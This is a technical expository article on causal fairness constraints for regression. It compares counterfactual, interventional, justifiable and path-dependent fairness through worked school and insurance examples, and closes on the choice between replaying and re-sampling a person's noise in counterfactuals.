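# Causal fairness constraints for regression, with replayed or re-sampled noise

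## The regression problem and the causal model behind it

Regression predicts a number, such as a student's grade next year, the price of an insurance policy, or the loss a lender should expect on a loan. When the number concerns a person, those who build the model often want to limit how far a protected attribute such as race or sex can influence it. One kind of limit, called causal, requires that a person receive the same prediction as if that attribute had been different, an idea that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Data alone do not determine what "had been different" means, so imposing such a limit requires both a prediction task and a model of how the attribute affects everything else about the person.

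### Predicting with the protected attribute in hand

Let Y be the number to predict, X a person's observed features and S the protected attribute. The mathematics starts once somebody has decided which attributes deserve protection; Kusner and colleagues take that decision as given, whatever definition of fairness follows. A predictor is a function f that turns X and S into a number f(X, S). The usual measure of its quality is the mean squared error E[(Y − f(X, S))²], where E denotes an average over the population. The predictor with the smallest error is the conditional expectation f⋆(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s], the average outcome among people who share the same features and attribute. Any other predictor does worse by its average squared distance from f⋆:

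E[(Y − f(X, S))²] = E[(Y − f⋆(X, S))²] + E[(f⋆(X, S) − f(X, S))²]

No predictor can remove the first term on the right. The second term is the excess risk, which includes any loss of accuracy from a fairness constraint.

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) study this task under awareness, which means that S is available both when the analyst fits the model and when someone uses it. Their example is a school that predicts next year's course grade from this year's coursework. They assume that both coursework and grades reflect systemic biases, so a model that accurately predicts the recorded grades will reproduce those biases.

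### Why deleting S does not remove its influence

Leaving S out of the inputs, which the literature calls fairness through unawareness, fails as a remedy because other features carry the same information. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of browsing history, where a combination of features can reveal the attribute. Removing every such proxy reduces accuracy, and some proxies are hard to find. Sharma describes a yes/no feature that is "no" for everybody outside a group and "yes" for only some of its members. This feature may be only weakly associated with the group overall, but each "yes" identifies a member with certainty.

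Deleting S can even introduce a disparity. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars, while drivers of a certain race prefer red cars without being any more aggressive. Let V be aggressiveness, with mean 0 and variance 1, let S be 0 or 1 for two equally large racial groups, and let X = V + S measure the taste for red cars. Accident risk Y equals V, so the two groups have the same average risk. An insurer that sees both X and S can compute X − S, which equals V, and predict without error. An insurer that sees only X fits the line 0.8X − 0.4, which is 0.8V + 0.8S − 0.4. Its predictions are 0.8 higher for drivers in group 1 than for equally aggressive drivers in group 0, because it cannot subtract S from X without knowing S.

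A more direct approach constrains the predictions themselves. Demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in every group, meaning that P(f(X, S) ≤ t | S = s) is the same for every s at every threshold t. For numerical predictions, equal averages are not enough, because two groups with the same average can still differ in how widely their predictions spread.

Parity without access to S leads back to the problem of proxies. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, characterised the most accurate predictor that satisfies parity for two groups without using S as an input. It depends on the features through only two quantities. One is the ordinary best prediction E[Y | X = x]. The other is proportional to

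P(S = 1 | X = x)/p₁ − P(S = 2 | X = x)/p₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares of the population. That second quantity is in effect an estimate of the person's group, so the predictor may rest on features irrelevant to Y merely because they are informative about S. Nor does it generally work to guess S first and then correct as though the guess were right: Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, find that such corrections leave the groups' predictions apart. These are good technical reasons for working with S in hand. The law may point the other way, since Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that treating similar people differently because of a protected attribute is in some cases illegal.

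Parity also takes no account of why groups differ. Loftus and colleagues revisit graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, when the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Each department admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, so parity nearly held within departments. It failed overall because more of the women had applied to the most selective departments. Deciding which comparison matters requires a causal judgement, stated or not, about what led women to apply where they did, and a view on whether that cause is objectionable.

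### Structural causal models

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, argues that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. For instance, one cannot tell from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. A structural causal model (SCM) is a way to write down such assumptions. It has one equation for each variable it explains, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and of exogenous variables, which are the causes the model leaves unexplained. It also has a probability distribution for the exogenous variables. These variables are the only source of randomness, so once their values are fixed, the equations determine everything else. The model represents a person as one setting of the exogenous variables.

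An intervention replaces an equation. Under do(S = s), the equation for S gives way to the constant s and the other equations stay as they are. The distribution that another variable then has is its interventional law. This can differ from the distribution among people who merely happen to have S = s, as a small model adapted from Loftus and colleagues shows. Let Z be family income, T the amount of tutoring a pupil receives and Y the pupil's grade, each measured from its average, with

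Z = U₁,  T = Z + U₂,  Y = T + Z + U₃,

where U₁, U₂ and U₃ are independent standard normal variables. Three different causal questions have three different answers here.

The observational question is how well pupils do if they already receive one unit more tutoring than average. They score 1.5 above average. The tutoring contributes 1, and the other 0.5 arises because such pupils tend to come from richer families. The interventional question is how well pupils would do on average if the school gave every pupil that extra unit. They would score 1 higher, because do(T = 1) cuts the link between income and tutoring.

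The counterfactual question is what grade a particular pupil, with Z = 1, T = 1 and Y = 3, would have had without the extra tutoring. Pearl's procedure for answering it has three steps.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the pupil's exogenous variables from what was observed. The equations give U₁ = 1, U₂ = 0 and U₃ = 1.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for T by T = 0.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the altered equations with the inferred values: Y = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

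In this case the observations determine the exogenous variables exactly. Often they only narrow down the possible values, so abduction yields a probability distribution over those values and the answer is also a distribution. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions from counterfactuals by the distribution used for the exogenous variables. An interventional calculation draws them from their distribution in the whole population, while a counterfactual one draws them from that distribution updated on what has already happened.

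The counterfactual question requires more information than the interventional one, and a larger sample does not provide it. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes two hypothetical groups of patients. In each group, 40% would survive untreated and 60% would survive with treatment. In the first group, the treatment saves 20% and harms nobody. In the second, it saves 50% and kills 30%. A perfect randomised trial would give the same two survival rates for both groups, because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. The trial therefore identifies the distribution of outcomes under each condition, but not how each patient's two outcomes are paired.

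An SCM fills that gap through the assumed form of its equations. Wu and Wang note that the three-step procedure requires an SCM that describes how the data arose, and exogenous variables that the analyst can identify or estimate from it. Both requirements are hard to meet when the subject is a person's schooling or credit history.

### The notation and a running example

For fair regression the model can be compact. The features arise as

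X = φ(V, S, ε),

and the prediction is f(X, S). V is a latent background variable, meaning an unobserved cause of the features on which a prediction may legitimately depend. The noise ε covers every remaining disturbance. In the student illustration of Generali Lince and colleagues, V is intrinsic ability, S is gender, X is coursework, and ε includes such accidents as a distracting neighbour during homework. The outcome Y lies downstream of X. Readers who go back to Kusner and colleagues should expect different letters: they write A for the protected attribute and U for latent variables, and their V is the set of observed variables.

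The model assumes that V is independent of S, so V has the same distribution in every group and cannot account for differences between their features. This assumption is partly empirical and partly a judgement about what counts as legitimate background. The model also assumes that ε is independent of S given V. Together, these assumptions make S unconfounded, so among people with the same V, the features observed in group s have the same distribution as they would under do(S = s). The gap between observing and intervening in the tutoring model therefore does not arise for S. Intervening on S still differs from asking a counterfactual about one person, which can either keep that person's realised ε or draw a new one.

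The constraints are easy to compute in a small example. A school has two equal-sized groups of students, all with the same known V. The noise is uniform on [−1, 1] in both groups, and each student's only other feature is a score.

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| S | protected attribute | 0 or 1, half the students each |
| V | latent background variable | known, the same for everyone |
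| ε | noise | uniform on [−1, 1] |
| X | observed features | V and a score: 70 + 10ε if S = 0, 60 + 5ε if S = 1 |
| Y | outcome to predict | next year's grade |
| f⋆(X, S) | best unconstrained prediction | equal to the score |

Scores are spread evenly from 60 to 80 in group 0, with an average of 70, and from 55 to 65 in group 1, with an average of 60. Since V and ε have the same distribution in both groups, only S causes the difference in scores between the groups. The plus sign in 60 + 5ε is a causal assumption of the kind Pearl describes, because 60 − 5ε would produce the same distribution of scores.

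Deleting S changes no student's prediction here, because the best prediction is the score itself, and the formula never used S. Much of the information about group membership that the deletion was meant to hide can also be recovered from the score. Everyone above 65 belongs to group 0 and everyone below 60 to group 1, so the score determines the group for 62.5% of the students. Each of the remaining students belongs to group 1 with probability 2/3.

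## Stating the fairness requirement

Some causal fairness constraints compare whole populations and others compare a person with the same person in an altered world. They also differ in what they hold fixed when S changes. To put them in one notation, write f_s for the prediction that someone with background V and noise ε receives when an intervention sets S to s:

f_s = f(φ(V, s, ε), s)

In the school example the unconstrained prediction is the score itself, so f₀ = 70 + 10ε and f₁ = 60 + 5ε.

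### Comparing populations

The weakest constraint requires the averages to be equal, E[f_s] = E[f_s′], for every pair of groups s and s′. A stronger one requires f_s and f_s′ to have the same distribution over the population. Since nothing confounds S in this model, the stronger constraint is equivalent to demographic parity. The unconstrained prediction violates both constraints.

The school could equalise the averages by subtracting 5 from every score in group 0 and adding 5 to every score in group 1. The predictions become 65 + 10ε and 65 + 5ε. A student with ε = 0.8 would then receive 73 in group 0 and 69 in group 1, while a student with ε = −0.8 would receive 57 in group 0 and 61 in group 1. Half the students are better off in group 0 and the other half in group 1, but neither effect is visible in the averages.

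Requiring equal distributions does not solve the problem. Suppose the school predicts 65 + 7.5ε in group 0 and 65 − 7.5ε in group 1, so that it ranks the students in group 1 in reverse order of their scores. Predictions in both groups are spread evenly from 57.5 to 72.5, but a student with ε = 0.8 receives 71 in group 0 and 59 in group 1.

Kusner and colleagues make this objection in general terms, noting that a constraint on population averages does not prevent a predictor from strongly favouring half the people and strongly harming the rest. Loftus and colleagues give an extreme case for yes/no decisions. S is 0 or 1, and a hidden fair coin determines whether a person's decision equals S or 1 − S. Half of each group gets a yes, but every person would get the opposite decision if their S changed.

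Kusner and colleagues argue that anyone who calls such exact cancellation unlikely in practice is already making a claim about individual counterfactuals, and should make it openly. Still, Loftus and colleagues concede that the population comparison has the advantage of not requiring a joint distribution for two outcomes that nobody can observe together. The cancellation objection also assumes that a student keeps the same ε when S changes, whereas Generali Lince and colleagues draw a new one.

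### Fixing other variables by intervention

A population comparison can detect more if the intervention sets other variables as well. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, call a decision rule K-fair, for a chosen set of variables K, if its results have the same distribution under do(S = s, K = k) as under do(S = s′, K = k) for every value k. Their example is a college where department A admits only qualified men and department B admits only qualified women. Half the applicants of each sex apply to each department, and half are qualified. Both sexes therefore have an admission rate of 1/4 (the paper prints 1/2), so comparing the two populations shows no difference. If an intervention sends everyone to department A, half the men and none of the women are admitted.

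Salimi and colleagues call a rule interventionally fair if it is K-fair for every possible K. This rules out some predictors that seem fair, such as the car insurer's formula X − S, which recovers a driver's aggressiveness V exactly. If an intervention fixes X at x, the formula gives x − s, which changes with S, so the predictor is not K-fair for K = {X}. In general, when K contains all the features, K-fairness requires f(x, s) = f(x, s′). A predictor then cannot use S to correct features that S has distorted, so interventional fairness is a poor fit for anyone who has access to S.

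Salimi and colleagues also find interventional fairness too restrictive, but their reason is that it allows no legitimate route from S to the decision. They propose justifiable fairness, which lets the user list admissible variables through which S may influence the decision, and requires K-fairness only for sets K that contain all of them. A second college, with department as the admissible variable, illustrates why they intervene on department instead of comparing applicants within each one. Half of each sex is qualified, and both departments admit exactly the qualified applicants. Department A admits 80% of the women who apply to it and 100% of the men, while department B admits 20% and 44.4%, so women seem disadvantaged in both. The gaps arise entirely from who applied where. Women split evenly between the departments, but the figures imply that only a tenth of the men applied to A, all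 of them qualified. If an intervention sends everyone to A, half of each sex is admitted.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, intervene on a proxy in place of S. For them a proxy P is a variable that S influences and that should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language spoken at home. They require predictions to have the same distribution under do(P = p) and do(P = p′). In a linear example,

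P = αS + N₁,  X = γS + βP + N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are noise terms independent of each other and of S. The predictor X − βP satisfies the requirement. It equals γS + N₂, however, so it still changes with S. The constraint removes only the influence that passes through the proxy. Nor can the analyst read β off a simple regression of X on P, because S affects both.

### Comparing a person with themselves

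Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, applies to one person at a time. For all x, s and s′ it requires that

P(f_s ≤ t | X = x, S = s) = P(f_s′ ≤ t | X = x, S = s) for every t.

Both sides condition on the person's actual features and group. The only randomness is in V and ε, whose values abduction may not fully determine.

In the school example, abduction determines ε exactly. A student in group 0 with a score of 78 has ε = 0.8, and would have scored 64 in group 1. The unconstrained prediction therefore changes from 78 to 64, which violates the definition. A predictor that gives 65 + 7.5ε in both groups satisfies it. The school computes this prediction as 65 + 0.75(score − 70) in group 0 and 65 + 1.5(score − 60) in group 1, so the student receives 71 in either group.

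A predictor always passes if it uses only variables that S does not influence. These variables can include causes of S, such as a mother's race when S is her child's race. Kusner and colleagues argue that an analyst who objects to using the mother's race should treat it as protected too. The definition does not require accuracy, so a constant prediction passes. It can also rule out a perfect forecast. If prejudiced employers reject some qualified applicants because of their race, and those applicants later default on loans because they have no income, then race is a cause of default. A lender who predicted every default correctly would then violate the definition.

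Kusner and colleagues also mention a stricter version, which requires the two predictions to be equal with probability one:

P(f_s = f_s′ | X = x, S = s) = 1

Two random quantities can have the same distribution without being equal, so this appears to demand more. For a predictor that computes its output from X and S alone, it does not:

1. Condition on X = x and S = s. Every combination of V and ε that is still possible satisfies φ(V, s, ε) = x, since otherwise the person would have had different features.
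2. It follows that f_s = f(x, s), a single number, even if V and ε remain uncertain.
3. Counterfactual fairness requires f_s′ to have the same distribution as f_s. So f_s′ also equals f(x, s) with probability one.

The two versions can differ when a prediction depends on something that X and S do not reveal. Kusner and colleagues give the case of noise drawn independently in each world. The versions can also differ for a deterministic function of the latent variables and X, although they state otherwise. Let X = S, let V be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let the prediction be 1 if V and X differ and 0 if they match. X carries no information about V, so the prediction is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the value of S, and counterfactual fairness holds. But changing S always reverses the prediction, so the predictions before and after the change agree with probability zero, and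 the stricter version detects the unfairness. Salimi and colleagues discuss an equivalent example but incorrectly write that even the stricter version fails to detect it.

The equivalence makes counterfactual fairness very demanding when X and S do not determine a person's latent variables. Suppose V and ε are independent standard normal variables, with X = V + ε in group 0 and X = V − ε in group 1. Since V + ε and V − ε are independent, a person's actual score gives no information about the score they would have had in the other group. The predictor must therefore be constant across almost all scores.

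Predicting V would satisfy the definition, but V is unobserved. The algorithm of Kusner and colleagues learns a function g(V) and reports its average over the values of V still possible given x and s. With g(V) = V, that average is X/2 in both groups, so it changes whenever X does. The reported prediction can therefore violate the definition even when g(V) is counterfactually fair.

It may seem simpler to intervene on S and compare people who have the same features. Kusner and colleagues use the model X = S + V with the prediction λV to explain why this goes wrong. Under do(S = s), someone with X = x must have V = x − s, so

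E[λV | do(S = s), X = x] − E[λV | do(S = s′), X = x] = λ(x − s) − λ(x − s′) = λ(s′ − s).

The paper prints the opposite sign. The difference is nonzero either way, but the prediction is still counterfactually fair because changing a person's S changes X without changing V, and hence λV. In the insurance example, drivers with X = 1 have V = 1 under do(S = 0) and V = 0 under do(S = 1), so the calculation compares an aggressive driver with an average one. Loftus and colleagues point out that if S affects X, no individual keeps the same X while S varies. Kilbertus and colleagues define an individual version of the proxy constraint for people with equal X. It has the same limitation, and they acknowledge that it may compare people who differ in unobserved ways.

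### Allowing some routes from S to the prediction

Analysts sometimes accept part of the influence of S, as in the standard example of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Kusner and colleagues judge women's lower overall admission rate acceptable if the choice of department was under the applicant's control. If sex also affects admission directly, they want a constraint that rules out the direct effect but allows the effect through department choice.

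In their path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness, the analyst lists the causal routes from S to the outcome that count as unfair. Any feature that lies on none of these routes keeps its observed value in both the actual and counterfactual worlds. For example, if department D is such a feature and a person chose department d, then, given X = x and S = s, the prediction must have the same distribution under do(S = s, D = d) as under do(S = s′, D = d). When every feature lies on an unfair route, the definition reduces to ordinary counterfactual fairness.

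Loftus and colleagues extend the example with a source of funding that sex also affects. Suppose S = 1 for women, D is a numerical measure of how selective the department is, and funding F, measured from some baseline, follows

F = 3D − 2S + N,

with N independent of S and D. The analyst accepts the effect of sex that passes through D and rejects the direct penalty of 2. Consider a woman with D = 1 and F = 2, for whom N = 1. Had she been a man who applied to the same department, F would have been 4. A predictor may not use F alone, but it may use D and the corrected quantity F + 2S, which is 4 in both worlds.

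Kilbertus and colleagues derive the same kind of correction for linear models and note that it requires S as an input. Without S, the only sure way to remove the direct penalty is to ignore F, which also discards the acceptable influence of D on funding. The correction violates justifiable fairness even if D is admissible, because F + 2S still changes with S when an intervention fixes both D and F.

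All these methods require someone to judge which causal paths are legitimate. Kilbertus and colleagues make this judgement by naming "resolving" variables, and Salimi and colleagues by naming "admissible" ones. In the Berkeley admissions case, this judgement is open to dispute. Loftus and colleagues note that the original 1975 analysis blamed women's socialisation and education for steering them towards crowded, poorly funded fields. On that view, department choice transmits an earlier unfairness.

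Data cannot replace the causal model here either. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal models that produce the same joint distribution of S, the features, the outcome and the best prediction, so no statistic computed from that distribution can distinguish them. In one model, S influences the best prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other, S also influences the prediction along paths that no resolving variable blocks.

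*Counterfactual fairness: removing direct effects through regularization* (Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou, 2020) uses the term "counterfactual fairness" for a weaker requirement than the one Kusner and colleagues define. It requires that a model not learn the effect S has on the outcome when all other features stay fixed. The school's unconstrained prediction would meet this requirement despite the ten-point gap in averages, because it depends on the score alone.

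### The dispute over intervening on race or sex

All these requirements except the proxy constraint set S to a new value and keep V the same. Critics doubt that this makes sense when S is race or sex. Part of the difficulty is practical. Kilbertus and colleagues observe that interventions on such attributes are hard to conceive of, particularly for an individual, and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial, so they use proxies instead.

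A deeper objection concerns what race and sex are. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) argues that race cannot be switched while the rest of a person stays the same, because social relations and meanings make the category what it is. *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies this argument to causal diagrams. An arrow from sex to a social outcome treats the two as separate, but the paper holds that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) concludes that social categories often cannot be manipulated in the way counterfactuals require. If these critics are right, the school's problem starts with V, because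 there may be no fact about which parts of a student's background would stay the same if the student's sex were different.

Kusner and colleagues had already addressed the practical difficulty. They regard race and sex as summaries of complex events, and think it counterproductive to deny that either can be a cause. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be feasible even if nobody could perform them all together. For example, experimenters who randomise the names on job applications intervene on perceived race. Loftus and colleagues add a more modest reading, in which the counterfactual compares two hypothetical people with the same background variables but different values of S. On this reading, the structural equations express assumptions about how unfairness arises, which others can criticise.

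These replies deal reasonably well with the complaint that no one can change a person's race. They do not answer the claim about what the categories are, because comparing two people with the same V and different S makes sense only if V can be specified separately from S. The causal reading is easiest to defend when S refers to a particular event, such as a teacher seeing the name on a piece of homework. But a narrower S has fewer effects, so the resulting fairness constraint is weaker. Changing the name on an application can show how an employer responds to it, but not how race affected the applicant's schooling.

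### What an analyst must know

The constraints require different amounts of causal knowledge. Constraints that compare populations require the interventional distributions of the predictions, but not the structural equations. Salimi and colleagues also give a condition that an analyst can check in the training data, provided the data don't contradict any independence the causal model implies. If the outcome is independent of the inadmissible variables given the admissible ones, any classifier that uses all the admissible variables and closely approximates the outcome's probabilities is justifiably fair.

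Comparisons for one person generally require knowing more of the causal model. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, study how to allocate resources such as advanced classes while limiting how much anyone gains because of their group. They note that limiting this gain for each individual, given all of their features, generally requires knowing every structural equation in full. If the analyst drops the features that S influences, only the equation for the outcome is needed.

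Dropping those features makes counterfactually fair prediction possible without equations, but the analyst must know which features they are. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, address the common case in which data and background knowledge determine only some of the causal directions. Their method sorts features into those that S definitely influences, possibly influences, and definitely does not influence. They find that if S has no causes in the graph, an analyst can achieve counterfactual fairness as though the whole graph were known. They assume no hidden common causes and no selection bias. The approach may leave little to predict with, because race or sex influences most observed features. In the school example, it excludes the score and leaves only V.

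| Constraint | What must stay the same | What it still permits | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages under do(S = s) | The average prediction | Different spreads; gains for some people that offset losses for others | The average effect of S on predictions |
| Equal distributions under do(S = s) | The distribution of predictions in the population | Opposite effects on individuals that cancel out | The interventional law of the predictions |
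| No proxy discrimination | The distribution of predictions when the proxy P changes | Influence of S that bypasses P | The effect of P on the features, separated from that of S |
| Interventional fairness | The distribution of predictions, whichever other variables an intervention fixes | Individual effects that cancel through unobserved causes | The causal graph; a graph with no directed path from S to the prediction is sufficient |
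| Justifiable fairness | The same, whenever the intervention fixes all admissible variables | Influence of S through admissible variables | A list of admissible variables, and either the graph or the independence condition |
| Counterfactual fairness | The distribution of one person's prediction, given their x and s | Use of S to undo its effect on the features | Structural equations and the distribution of V and ε; for predictors that avoid everything S influences, only a list of what it influences |
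| Stricter counterfactual fairness | The person's prediction itself | The same, for a predictor computed from X and S | The same |
| Path-dependent counterfactual fairness | The distribution of one person's prediction, with accepted features at their observed values | Influence of S through accepted features | A judgement about each route, and equations for features on the unfair routes |

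## Choosing whether to replay or re-sample the noise

To compare one person across two groups, the analyst must decide what happens to that person's noise. If a student scored 75 with a particular ε, replaying the noise keeps that ε in the counterfactual world, while re-sampling replaces it with a new draw. The same predictor can satisfy a fairness constraint under one method and violate it under the other.

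### How each counterfactual works

Both rules follow Pearl's three steps and keep the person's V. For a person with features x in group s, they give the prediction in group s′ as follows.

| Step | Replay | Re-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | Infer V and ε from x and s | Infer V from x and s |
| Action | Set S = s′ | Set S = s′ and draw ε′, an independent copy of ε |
| Prediction | f(φ(V, s′, ε), s′) | f(φ(V, s′, ε′), s′) |

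Generali Lince and colleagues re-sample the noise. They assume that V = ψ(X, S) for a known function ψ. If the predictor uses random numbers, they draw those again too.

Suppose the school uses its counterfactually fair predictor, 65 + 7.5z, where z is a student's standing within their own group, from −1 at the bottom to 1 at the top. This is the most accurate predictor that satisfies the re-sampled constraint. A student in group 0 with a score of 75 is halfway between the group's average and its top, so z = 0.5 and the prediction is 68.75.

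Replay infers ε = 0.5 and gives the student a score of 62.5 in group 1. That is again halfway between the average and the top, so the prediction is again 68.75. Re-sampling discards the 0.5, so the student's score in group 1 could be anything from 55 to 65, and the prediction anything from 57.5 to 72.5, with an average of 65.

The rules differ even when S stays the same. If the analyst sets S to 0 for this student, who is already in group 0, replay returns 68.75. Re-sampling draws a new ε and returns a random value between 57.5 and 72.5. Re-sampling therefore violates consistency, the principle that setting a variable to its actual value changes nothing. Generali Lince and colleagues call this desirable because they want to average out shocks peculiar to one occasion. Re-sampling still preserves equality in distribution, meaning that across all students in group 0 with the same V, the re-sampled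 predictions have the same distribution as the actual ones. This equality does not hold for the individual student with a score of 75, whose actual prediction is certain.

As a result, the same formula for counterfactual fairness means different things under replay and re-sampling. Under replay, it compares a person's actual prediction with the one they would have received in the other group, whereas under re-sampling it compares two newly drawn predictions, one for each group, neither of which is the actual prediction.

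Generali Lince and colleagues present re-sampling as an instance of what Kusner and colleagues call level 2, where latent variables are non-deterministic causes of the features. Replay fits that description equally well, since V can leave X partly undetermined while ε determines the rest and keeps its value across worlds. Kusner and colleagues also write that parallel worlds share the same background variables, which in their framework include every unobserved cause. Replay is therefore the literal reading of the original definition, and re-sampling is a variant of it.

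### Why re-sampling needs only interventional laws

Suppose the analyst knows that a student has V = v. The re-sampled prediction in group s′ is f(φ(v, s′, ε′), s′). Because ε is independent of S given V, this prediction has the same distribution as the actual predictions for students in group s′ with V = v, and as the predictions for students with V = v under do(S = s′).

The student's own score enters this calculation only through v, so two students with the same V have the same re-sampled counterfactual even if one scored 61 and the other 79. Generali Lince and colleagues can therefore prove that their constraint is equivalent to conditional demographic parity. This also makes the constraint interventional, although they call it counterfactual.

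In *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, De Lara (2025) distinguishes average treatment effects by what the analyst conditions on. If nothing else confounds the comparison, interventional distributions determine the average effect among people who share a characteristic that the treatment does not influence. They do not generally determine the average effect among people who also had a particular outcome. Re-sampling conditions only on V, which S does not influence, while replay also conditions on the score, which S does influence.

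### Two causal models that no experiment can separate

The school assumes the plus model, in which scores in group 1 are 60 + 5ε. The minus model changes this to 60 − 5ε. Both models have the same interventional distributions, but the student with ε = 0.5 would score 62.5 in group 1 under the plus model and 57.5 under the minus model.

| | Plus model | Minus model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in group 1 | Uniform from 55 to 65 | Uniform from 55 to 65 |
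| Score in group 1 of a student with ε = 0.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| That student's prediction in group 0 | 68.75 | 68.75 |
| That student's prediction in group 1 | 68.75 | 61.25 |
| Re-sampled constraint | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Replay constraint | Satisfied | Violated |

The minus model is plausible. Suppose ε measures how outspoken a student is in class, and teachers reward outspokenness in boys (group 0) but penalise it in girls (group 1). An outspoken boy would then have received a lower prediction if he had been a girl, and a quiet boy would have received a higher one. The school's predictor still satisfies the re-sampled constraint because these two effects cancel across the group.

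An experiment would not settle which model holds. Even if the school could assign students to groups at random, it would see only one score per student, just as Wu and Wang's example has only one outcome per patient. De Lara distinguishes this problem from the common objection that nobody can randomise race or sex. Even if researchers agreed on how to randomise race, they could never observe what would have happened to the same person had their race been different.

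The choice between the models matters in practice if we require replay. In the minus model, a student who scored 75 in group 0 would have scored 57.5 in group 1, and one who scored 65 would have scored 62.5. A predictor that satisfies replay must give the same value to each student's actual and counterfactual scores, so if its predictions rise with the score in group 0, they must fall with the score in group 1.

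A cautious school might look for a predictor that satisfies replay in both models. Such a predictor must treat z and −z alike, so it can use only how far a student's score is from the group average, not whether it is above or below. At any given distance, the scores above and below the group average have a mean of 65 across the two groups. The most accurate predictor of this kind therefore ignores the score and predicts 65 for everyone.

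### What two worlds can share

The plus and minus models are two extremes of a range, which De Lara describes by separating the interventional laws from the coupling between them. Experiments can often test the laws but cannot test the coupling. In De Lara's main example, a trial assigns patients a dose t between 0 and 10, and their health score then has a normal distribution with mean 10 sin(πt/14) and variance 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. What would her score have been with a dose of 6, for which the average is about 9.7?

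Three models agree perfectly with the trial but give Alice different scores. If the same noise is added at every dose, she stays 2.8 below average and scores 6.9. If the noise changes sign between the two doses, she scores 12.6. De Lara's third model gives each patient a different but correlated noise term for each dose. The correlation between these two doses is about 0.61, so Alice's score averages 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

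Analysts usually write down the first model, often without treating it as a choice. De Lara points out that adding noise to a mean always preserves ranks, so a patient at a given percentile for one dose would be at the same percentile for any other. De Lara also warns against claiming that one can assume "without loss of generality" that an outcome rises with its noise. The assumption is harmless for interventional questions, but it determines the answers to questions about individuals.

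To make the choice visible, De Lara draws correlated standard normal variables, one for each world, and converts each into an outcome at the same percentile of that world's distribution. The conversion depends only on the interventional laws, and the correlation carries the whole counterfactual assumption. For the school, let the two normal variables have correlation ρ. Then ρ = 1 gives the plus model and ρ = −1 the minus model. For a student with standing z in group 0, the average standing in group 1 is

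2Φ(ρe/√(2 − ρ²)) − 1, where e = Φ⁻¹((1 + z)/2)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The student with a score of 75 has e = 0.674, which gives the following values.

| Correlation ρ | Score in group 1 | Prediction in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 68.75 |
| 0.5 | 61.0 on average | 66.5 on average |
| 0 | 60 on average | 65 on average |
| −0.5 | 59.0 on average | 63.5 on average |
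| −1 | 57.5 | 61.25 |

For any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, every score from 55 to 65 remains possible for this student in group 1. Replay requires a predictor computed from X and S to give exactly the same value in both worlds, so with V fixed, it must give the same prediction for every score in both groups. Under replay, the prediction can depend on the score only if the score in one group exactly determines the score in the other, which is a very strong assumption about coursework.

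At ρ = 0, replay and re-sampling give the imagined score in group 1 the same distribution, but 65 + 7.5z violates the replay constraint and satisfies the re-sampled one. The results differ because replay compares the spread of predictions in group 1 with the student's actual value of 68.75, while re-sampling compares it with an equally wide spread in group 0.

Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, go further and drop the requirement that a causal model link the worlds. They put one joint probability distribution on all pairs of possible outcomes, one from each world. The worlds can then share nothing, which makes them independent, share everything, which means either determines the other, or share any amount in between. In their simplest example, a coin is flipped in both worlds, and the results match half the time if the worlds share nothing and always if they share everything.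 They note that an ordinary SCM has maximal sharing by definition, because both worlds have the same noise and the same equations, except for the equations an intervention replaces.

One of their examples comes close to re-sampling. In it, a patient has a 90% chance of surviving a disease. The patient's underlying health is the same in both worlds, but other sources of chance are not. The joint probabilities are 0.89 for surviving in both worlds, 0.09 for dying in both, and 0.01 for each mixed result. A patient who died in one world therefore has a 90% chance of dying in the other. We get exactly these probabilities if eight patients in nine are certain to survive and the ninth has a one-in-ten chance of surviving, drawn afresh in each world. Health then corresponds to V, and the fresh draw to ε′.

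Under this framework, an analyst who presents re-sampling as an account of what would have happened to a particular student is still choosing a coupling. The claim "your score would have been an independent draw from the other group's distribution" is as untestable as "you would have kept your rank." The analyst can test the constraint, because it compares two distributions and the result does not depend on the coupling between them.

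### The case for re-sampling

Generali Lince and colleagues argue on moral grounds for re-sampling the noise, because accidents such as the distracting neighbour are external disturbances. A student would have no obvious claim to the same quiet evening if their gender were different. On this view, a fair comparison holds the student's own characteristics fixed and averages over such accidents.

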